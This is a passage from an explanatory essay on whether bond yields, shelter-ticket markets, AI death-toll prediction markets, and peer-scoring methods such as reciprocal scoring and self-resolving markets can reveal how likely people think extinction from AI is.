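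The current version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi again found that yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and that the falls lasted about six weeks. They then divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters' expected date for artificial general intelligence moved closer or further away. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, but showed no clear change around the 13 where it moved further away.

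To check whether chance could explain the result, they also picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the fall around the 17 releases had a 0.7% probability of arising by chance if they counted 15 trading days on either side, and 4% if they counted 30. The result remained statistically significant when they left out any single date, but not when they left out certain pairs or trios.

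The fall in yields is surprising, because news that AI was advancing faster should have raised them if it made people expect either doom or bliss. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release lowered the yearly chance people gave to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or lowered the growth they expected by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or did some of each.

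Fear of doom is unlikely to explain most of this. If it did, the yearly chance investors gave to an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases. That chance would have to have started at no less than 2.9%, or roughly one in four over a decade. But the ten-year real rate at the end of 2022 was only 1.6%, so without those beliefs it would have had to be below −1%.

Andrews and Farboodi also test whether extreme outcomes could be the full explanation. They compare the price of an ordinary government bond with the price of an inflation-protected one that pays on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should change both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. But for bonds of nine years or longer, the ratio changed around the time of the releases, though the statistical evidence is modest. Something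 besides the chance of doom or bliss must have changed, and lower expected inflation would be consistent with this.

Other economists have suggested reasons why yields could fall even when investors are optimistic about AI. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, argues that faster growth makes US government debt safer. By official estimates, if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly, the government loses $572 billion in revenue over ten years and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth should therefore leave it with much more money to repay its debts. But if investors had come to see a US default as less likely, insurance against it should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of that insurance.

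Another possibility is that AI makes the owners of companies richer while workers, worried about their wages, put more money into safe bonds. In one such model by Caleb Maresca, reported by Blockworks, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In an earlier model by Maresca, people race to buy a share of AI before it replaces their labor, and interest rates rise. Since the same economist can reasonably get either answer, we can't infer much about what investors believe from whether yields rise or fall.

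The average fall in yields may also depend on which models are included. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren finds that yields fall around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rise around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. The evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI is fairly good, but nobody has derived a probability of extinction from it.

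### Who would correct the market

All these calculations assume that bond prices reflect what investors believe. Critics of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the usual reason for assuming this does not hold for extinction. They accept that someone who knows the world will end in 2030 has no reason to save for retirement, but they deny that she can also profit by betting on higher interest rates.

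Suppose a bond will pay $1, adjusted for inflation, in ten years. At a real rate of 2.95% it costs 75 cents. A trader who expects doom thinks the rate should be 2 points higher, which would bring the price down to 62 cents. She borrows the bond, sells it for 75 cents, and hopes to buy it back for 62. But the price falls only if other investors become frightened too. If they stay calm until everyone dies, she never makes her 13 cents. She has the same problem as a trader who buys YES on doom in order to resell it.

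A trader who foresees a disaster can usually profit once other people recognize it. If she expects a pandemic, she can sell airline shares in January because everybody will agree by April that there is one. The expected profit leads her to trade early, which moves the price. Extinction offers no such profit, because nobody would be left to agree that she was right. A professional trader who bets on extinction also risks looking foolish and losing her job if it doesn't happen, with no bonus to gain if it does.

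One reply is that she can borrow, which doesn't require anyone else to change their mind. Chow and colleagues suggested that people who expect transformative AI could borrow at low rates and spend the money on AI safety. But Colbourn found that banks are reluctant to lend large sums to people without income or collateral. Pension funds and other big institutions could sell their long-term bonds, but a fund manager who expects doom has no right to spend the proceeds on herself.

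A better reply is that extinction might come with warning. AI could cause several years of very fast growth, or some serious accidents, before it killed everyone. Interest rates would then rise while traders were still alive to profit. With this reply, the market argument still works for people who expect a gradual build-up, but not for those who think a system could go from harmless to lethal in a few weeks.

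Savers who fear extinction can also raise interest rates by spending more, without trying to profit from anyone's mistake. But they would need a lot of money to have a noticeable effect. Suppose people who own 10% of all savings put the yearly risk of extinction at 5%, and everyone else puts it at zero. If all of them value each doubling of spending equally and can borrow freely, the market rate reflects the average belief weighted by wealth, which is 0.5%. An effect of half a percentage point could easily go unnoticed among the other causes of this year's rise in rates.

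Low real interest rates are therefore good evidence that the people who own most of the world's savings don't expect to die soon, or at least aren't acting as if they do. They are much weaker evidence that well-informed traders have looked into the danger and dismissed it, because those traders would have little reason to correct the price even if they thought the danger was real.

### People who expected to die

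The personal argument has better support. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new treatment for AIDS lengthened their lives. When researchers in another study there told people who underestimated their life expectancy that they would probably live longer, those people invested more in crops and livestock. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies from the Cold War found that people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less, though Chow and colleagues consider that evidence weak.

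Harold Camping's followers are the most extreme case. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, all but one of the followers chose $5 before Judgment Day over $500 four weeks later. The savings formula predicts this choice for people who are almost certain they won't be around to spend the later payment.

If these believers had owned most of the world's savings, nobody could have got a four-week loan at a normal rate in May 2011. They owned almost none of it, so a researcher looking only at bond yields could not have found them. The experiment worked because the believers were asked directly and because their date was close and exact, whereas people who fear AI seldom name a day.

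### The stock market in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, people with large savings did fear annihilation. President Kennedy told Americans about the Soviet missiles on the evening of 22 October 1962, and the Soviet Union backed down on 28 October. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2020) studied share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The US market fell by only about 7% during the crisis, and it fell less on the day after Kennedy's speech than on several days in May and June that year. Canadian shares had eleven worse days between 1960 and 1965, and Mexican shares rose on the day after the speech.

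Burdekin and Siklos measured uncertainty by how prone US share prices were to extreme daily moves. Greater uncertainty made little difference to returns on an average day, but on the worst 1% of days it went with much larger losses, and the increase was similar in all three countries. They conclude that investors thought nuclear war was very unlikely.

The small fall in share prices doesn't establish that. As Berezin argued about a later nuclear threat, an investor gains nothing by swapping shares for cash that would be just as worthless after the war. Burdekin and Siklos themselves note that selling short might not have worked if the result was "near-total obliteration". Fear of extinction could lower share prices only if people wanted to sell and spend the money immediately. The 7% fall more likely reflects the risk of a smaller war or a recession, after which investors would still have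 cared what their shares were worth.

Interest rates are a better test. Suppose savers had put the chance of extinction that month at 10%. A government bond due in six months would have lost a tenth of its value, raising its yearly yield by more than 20 percentage points. The yield on a ten-year bond would have risen by only about one point, because the same loss is spread over ten years. Short-term yields should therefore have risen far above long-term ones. Burdekin and Siklos report that the gap between ten-year and six-month yields was fairly stable during the crisis, and that when it did jump, long-term yields rose relative to short-term ones.

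So investors either thought extinction was very unlikely or didn't change their saving in response. The second is quite possible, since there were only four trading days between Kennedy's speech and the end of the crisis, too few for most people to sensibly spend their life savings. Commodity prices did rise on the day of the speech and the day after, but mostly because food became more expensive, which looks more like people stocking up for a war they hoped to survive.

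## Asking questions that can be settled before extinction

Bond yields respond to so many things that nobody can isolate the effect of extinction fears. Another approach is to change the question so that the bet pays out while people are still alive. Traders could buy an asset that stays valuable until shortly before extinction, or bet on smaller disasters or on what people will think later. A forecasting site could also score people against one another instead of against the outcome.

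### Tickets to a shelter

Robin Hanson suggested the first of these in *Refuge Markets* (2008). He imagined a shelter in a mine, stocked with years of food and power. It would house forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs at any time, and its doors would open every six months for supplies and new residents. Starting years in advance, traders would buy and sell tickets for the amateurs' places on particular dates.

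The holder of a winning ticket gets a place to live instead of money, so the ticket is most valuable exactly when a YES share on doom is worthless. A trader who expects other people to become frightened can also buy tickets early and resell them. This is safer than reselling a YES share, because somebody will always want the last ticket to a good shelter.

The price of a ticket also depends on interest rates and on how rich the buyers are. Hanson's later post *Compare Refuge, Resort* proposed correcting for this by pairing each refuge with a resort that is about as comfortable but offers little protection, such as a cheap hotel near an airport with the refuge dug underneath. A subsidized dealer would swap one kind of ticket for the other, and the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would measure the danger. Hanson estimated that a $2 million refuge could keep 36 people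 alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

Suppose a week in either place is worth $200 to a buyer if nothing happens. She thinks there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that week that would kill everyone outside. She would pay $1 million to survive it, and thinks a refuge ticket would give her a 50% chance of doing so. The resort ticket is then worth about $200 to her, and the refuge ticket about

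$200 + 0.0001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $250

The exchange rate is 1.25 resort tickets for each refuge ticket. If the week is ten years away and savings earn 4%, a resort ticket is worth $135 today and a refuge ticket $169, but the exchange rate is still 1.25 because waiting lowers both values by the same proportion. No exchange has managed to cancel out the cost of waiting in a ten-year market on extinction.

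We still can't work out the chance of a disaster from the exchange rate alone, because the rate depends on that chance multiplied by the chance that the ticket saves its holder and by what survival is worth to her. A rate of 1.25 could equally come from a one-in-2,000 chance of disaster and a shelter that works 10% of the time. One of Hanson's readers objected that the price of a ticket reflects "the world ending plus a lot of other stuff". This seems right unless we have a good estimate of the other stuff.

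For AI, the biggest unknown is whether a shelter would help. A hostile AI could search for shelters or wait for people to come out. If traders think the AI would kill everyone inside, the refuge ticket is worth no more than the resort ticket, and the exchange rate is 1 whether they put the chance of disaster at one in a million or one in two. Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, adds that ticket holders need time to reach the shelter and that somebody must still honor the tickets. These conditions could all hold in a slowly spreading pandemic but might all fail in a sudden attack by AI.

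Another reader predicted that the people in power would confiscate the tickets as soon as a war looked likely. Hanson replied in a later post that the prices remain useful as long as there is a substantial chance that a ticket will be honored. He mainly wanted to compare policies, for example by selling some tickets valid only if a geoengineering program goes ahead and others valid only if it doesn't. If confiscation is equally likely with or without the program, the comparison still works. But a 50% chance of confiscation would lower the exchange rate in the example from 1.25 to about 1.13, and a probability calculated from that rate would be off by a factor of two.

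The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a deeper problem in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*. A market becomes accurate partly because people with bad judgement lose money and have less to bet next time. Those who overestimate the risk of extinction gradually lose money, but those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. In the example, a trader who is sure there is no danger can profit every week by swapping a refuge ticket for 1.25 resort tickets. If the true risk is one in 10,000 a week, she can expect to keep doing this for about 190 years. By then, the people who were right will have lost a lot of money.

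### Smaller disasters

Armstrong suggested betting on near misses, such as an asteroid passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or an accident in a biology laboratory. These happen often enough that both optimists and pessimists would lose money when they are wrong. But nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each extinction, and a near miss can even be reassuring if it shows that the safeguards worked.

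Scrooge McDuck's Manifold markets get closer to the extinction question by covering AI disasters with various death tolls. Such a market can pay as soon as its creator decides that AI has killed enough people, or at the deadline if it hasn't. Prices for several death tolls form a curve, which one can try to extend to the death of everyone on Earth. *The curve of AI death* suggests starting from a power law, because plagues, wars and financial crashes roughly follow one. In a power law, making a disaster ten times larger divides its probability by the same factor, whatever size it started at.

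Suppose traders see a 20% chance that an AI disaster will kill at least 1,000 people within ten years, and a 5% chance that one will kill at least a million. The death toll has gone up a thousandfold and the probability has fallen to a quarter. On a power law, the probability of at least a billion deaths is a quarter of 5%, or 1.25%. The world has a little over eight billion people, and the same curve gives about 0.8% for a disaster that kills them all. For any number of deaths *N*,

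P(at least *N* deaths) = 5% × (1,000,000 / *N*)^0.2

Other curves fit the same two prices just as well.

| What happens beyond a million deaths | Chance of extinction within ten years |
| --- | --- |
| People always stop the disaster before it kills everyone | 0 |
| The number of digits in the death toll follows a bell curve | 0.4% |
| The power law continues | 0.8% |
| Half of all disasters this large kill everyone | 2.5% |
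| Every disaster this large kills everyone | 5% |

The two prices only limit the answer to between 0 and 5%, and any more precise estimate depends on the assumed curve. Many people who fear AI expect something close to the last row, with a few deaths from self-driving cars and perhaps some costly hacking, then everyone dying at once. McDuck calls this a "spikey" curve and doubts that thought experiments about AI are enough evidence for it. That doubt is reasonable, but the power law needs some justification too. People who expect a spike think a hostile AI would keep going, whereas past plagues and wars tended to end before they reached everyone.

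Even if the power law is right, small errors in the prices can noticeably change the extrapolated chance of extinction. If the price for a million deaths were 4 cents instead of 5, that chance would fall from 0.8% to 0.5%. With a no-trade range of 32 cents in a ten-year market, nobody would bother to correct a one-cent error.

A more serious problem is that these markets still have part of the flaw they were meant to avoid. Extinction would count as more than a million deaths, but nobody who bought YES on a million deaths would be alive to collect. Take a trader who agrees that AI has a 20% chance of killing at least 1,000 people and a 5% chance of killing at least a million, but who puts the chance of extinction at 4%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, she survives in 96. AI kills at least 1,000 people in 16 of those, and at least a million in only one. Ignoring the cost of waiting, she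 will pay up to 16.7 cents for a share on 1,000 deaths and about 1 cent for a share on a million. An observer who draws a power law through those two prices will estimate the chance of extinction at 0.03%, less than a hundredth of what she believes. The more of the 5% that traders assign to extinction, the lower the observer's estimate will be.

Somebody also has to decide which deaths AI caused. A trader asked McDuck how the market would resolve if a laboratory used AI to design a bioweapon that started a pandemic and killed more than ten million people. McDuck hadn't decided, but said the answer would depend partly on how much of the virus's infectiousness came from the AI's work. An obvious staff blunder or a poor safety record at the laboratory would count against calling it an AI disaster. These considerations are sensible, but traders can't quantify them in advance, and this matters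 because McDuck thinks engineered plagues are a large part of the risk.

### What people will think later

A trader who can't wait for the outcome could instead bet on what well-informed people will believe about it in a few years. Fox suggests this because people closer to an event should know more about it. For example, traders might bet on the probability that a panel of experts will give in 2030 for human extinction by 2100, with each YES share paying that percentage of a dollar. This market would settle in four years instead of 74.

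The idea relies on the fact that a rational forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that bad news over the next few years will raise her estimate to 40%, and an 80% chance that her estimate will fall to 2.5%. The average is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%, so if she expects the panel to react to the news as she would, a share on its answer is worth 10 cents to her.

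But only survivors can answer a poll, and the distortion this causes grows with the amount of danger that comes before the poll. An extreme example is Manifold's market *If humanity survives to 2100*, which settles by a poll in that year. Its creator promises to ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI experts and perhaps superintelligences what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The price was 38%, with only 17 traders. When one trader asked what would happen if the creator was dead by 2100, the creator replied that whoever was in charge should run the same poll.

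Suppose AI is either harmless or so dangerous that it has a 60% chance of killing everyone by 2075, and the evidence in 2023 favored neither view. The right estimate in 2023 was therefore 30%. Out of 100 possible futures, AI is dangerous in 50 and kills everyone in 30. That leaves 70 futures with experts to ask, 20 where AI was dangerous and 50 where it was harmless. If the experts work out which kind of AI they had and answer accordingly, they will say 60% in 20 futures and zero in 50, for an average of 17%. A trader who wants to make money should therefore value a share at 17 cents, even though she thinks the right number is 30%.

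The distortion would vanish if the experts answered the question as written. The question is what was reasonable to believe in 2023, and the answer is 30% in every future. But experts who have lived through decades of safe AI will find it hard to judge the evidence as if they didn't know how things turned out.

For a poll held soon, one can correct the result. If *h* is the chance of extinction before the poll and *s* is the average answer that the surviving experts will give, the total risk is

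*h* + (1 − *h*) × *s*

If the risk before 2030, *h*, is 1% and the expected answer is 9%, the total is 9.9%. No market can measure *h*, so someone has to estimate it, but a rough guess is enough when *h* is small.

A chain of short bets can forecast extinction risk at distant dates only if at least one group of forecasters says what it thinks without being paid for accuracy. Today's forecasters would predict the forecast made in five years, the forecasters at that point would predict the one made five years later, and so on until 2100. If all of them care only about their winnings, the chain fails in the same way as resale. The last group can collect only if humanity survives, so it answers zero, and so does every group before it.

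The result then depends heavily on who is in that group. One participant in the discussion of Fox's post suggested naming 20 young people now, all respected for their judgement, and asking them in 2040. The suggestion was for a bet on whether the first human-level AI will be a copy of a human brain, but the method would work for extinction too. Naming the judges early stops the winning side from choosing friendly ones later. It also gives traders 14 years to lobby them, and if the judges look up the market price before they answer, traders will partly be betting on a price they set themselves.

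Fox also proposed bets on milestones, such as the first discussion in Congress of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. He admits that such milestones are weak evidence. They measure how seriously people take the danger, and politicians can take a danger seriously for decades without it growing.

### Points on Metaculus

Metaculus scores forecasters against what happens, so the payout problem applies fully to its extinction questions. The site bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome. Its Baseline score is 0 for an answer of 50% and approaches 100 for a confident answer that proves right. Forecasters can't enter a probability below 0.1% or above 99.9%. The table shows how this scoring works for someone who believes the chance of extinction is 20%.

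| Forecast | Score if humanity survives | Score if humanity goes extinct | Average, by her own belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 5% | +93 | −332 | +8 |
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −897 | −99 |

Going by the last column, she should answer honestly, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* likewise tells forecasters to "predict your true belief on any question". That is sound advice for an election. But on a question about extinction, nobody will ever see the scores in the third column, and answering honestly lowers her score by 32 points in the only future where anyone can look it up.

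The site also calculates a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question and sums to zero across all forecasters. If one forecaster gives extinction a 20% chance, everyone else gives it 1%, and humanity survives, she scores −21. A pessimist who answers many such questions honestly will therefore fall in the rankings as long as humanity survives.

Few people can care much about points that arrive in January 2100, so most of the 1,800 forecasters on jzima's question have probably answered more or less sincerely. The weak incentive may do more harm by giving them no reason to work hard. The easiest approach is to copy the community's forecast, which is already on the screen. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021), one of whom was among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, estimated that a new user could reach the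 top 100 within a few months by doing this on every question.

Metaculus has since changed its scoring, and it now hides the community's forecast for the first part of many tournament questions. Copying the forecast is still a decent strategy where it is visible, so 1,800 forecasters on a question about extinction may represent far fewer independent opinions.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

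When the outcome can't be used to reward people, rewards can be based on their answers to the same question. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 methods for doing this, and gives global catastrophe as an example of an event that makes later rewards meaningless.

The simplest method pays two people if their answers match. It was first used to label pictures, and Lehmann illustrates the problem with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognizes the species, but doubts that her partner will, is more likely to be paid if she just types "lynx". Likewise, a forecaster who has found good evidence for a 30% risk of extinction, but expects everyone else to say 2%, is more likely to be paid if she says 2% and keeps her evidence to herself.

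*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two teams and paying each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. The organizers can then pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in, without waiting for the event.

Suppose the five members of the other team put the risk of extinction at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Their median is 3%, and Anna's prize shrinks with the square of the distance between her answer and that median. She doesn't know their answers, so she does best to report her guess of the median. If she believes the risk is 10% and thinks the other team is as careful and well informed as she is, she has no reason to expect a lower median, so she reports 10%. If she thinks the other team is complacent, she will report something lower.

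There is therefore a real danger that everyone will guess the consensus. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and who win a prize only if they all agree. They might all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each answer is stable, because anyone who deviates loses the prize. Zero and 100 million stop being stable if everybody knows that one of the three always does the serious work and expects that anyone else who did it would reach the same answer.

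Large teams help with some private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it can safely use it. A larger team doesn't help an engineer who has seen something alarming inside an AI company, because the other team has no chance of seeing it.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. A second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. The table gives the median error in standard deviations relative to the average of the third group, so lower numbers are better.

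| Group | People | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 |
| Scored against the outcome | 423 | −0.53 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| The superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

People scored on how well they predicted the superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as people scored on outcomes. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, they did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes but better than the group with no incentive.

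This is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the experiment didn't test the method as designed. The participants had to match a panel of experts rather than another team of people like themselves, and may have assumed that the experts would be close to the truth. The panel was competing for prizes based on outcomes. No panel could have that incentive on extinction, so nothing would tie either group's answers to reality.

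A second study came closer. Two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19, and each member was paid for matching the other team. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Agreement didn't guarantee accuracy. In August 2020, the forecasters' median prediction for American COVID-19 deaths that year was 280,000, but the true figure was just under 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 admitted sometimes reporting something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

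Lehmann also cites a 2025 study of unlikely events, which found that scoring people against a combination of other forecasts worked about as well as scoring them on outcomes. He finds the evidence for this family of methods "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend using them for real decisions, partly because participants often can't understand how their answers affect their pay.

### The method applied to extinction

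Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued for applying reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting one another's forecasts, to these questions. That summer, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it with 169 experts and superforecasters. Participants could earn bonuses for these predictions and for writing persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

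This is not necessarily a reason to trust the lower numbers, because someone whose own views are close to the middle of the group may find the group easier to predict without understanding the world any better. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. The superforecasters, who worried less about AI than the experts did, had underestimated its progress more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

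This method is particularly bad at detecting mistakes that forecasters share. In a survey connected with the tournament, members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in odds, such as one in a million, than when they answered in percentages. A commenter on the institute's announcement put the difference at a factor of about a million. Experts are probably less sensitive to the format, but nobody in that discussion knew how much less. If two teams both answer in percentages and the format raises both their estimates, the estimates will still match and both teams will win prizes.

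### A market that settles itself

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) turns the same idea into a market. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If it is 25%, a YES share pays 25 cents and a NO share pays 75.

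In the version without shares, each person earns money by improving on the forecast before hers. If the previous forecast was *q*₀, hers is *q* and the last one is *f*, her reward is proportional to

*f* × ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *f*) × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀))

Say she raises the forecast from 10% to 20%, with a scale of $100. She earns about $8.50 if the last forecast is 25%, and loses about $3.70 if it falls back to 10%. If she repeats the 10% instead, she neither earns nor loses anything, whatever the last forecast is.

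A forecaster might exaggerate to pull the last forecast towards her own. To prevent this, the organizers pay the last few people a flat fee, so that several others forecast between anyone whose reward depends on the last forecast and the last forecast itself. If each of them brings new information, her influence will mostly be gone by the end. With a flat fee for the last ten people and a one-in-110 chance of closing after each forecast, the market would score about 100 people on average and could finish within days.

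Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then each person's best strategy, as long as everyone else is honest. People could still all repeat the first number they see, and nobody could gain by being the only one to change their answer. But they would all earn zero, which is less than they could expect to earn in an honest market. Unlike simple matching, then, the design doesn't reward people for copying each other.

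The proof assumes that the participants would agree about extinction if they had the same information, and that each has a separate piece of it. Neither assumption fits the people who argue about AI well. They have mostly read the same arguments, and few of them changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, even though the organizers paid them to persuade one another. Srinivasan and colleagues hadn't yet tried the design on real people, and called such tests the most important next step.

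If participants start from different assumptions, the last forecast depends on who else is likely to take part. A self-resolving market among Manifold's traders might close at 14% and one among Metaculus forecasters at 2%, and each would pay everyone according to its rules.
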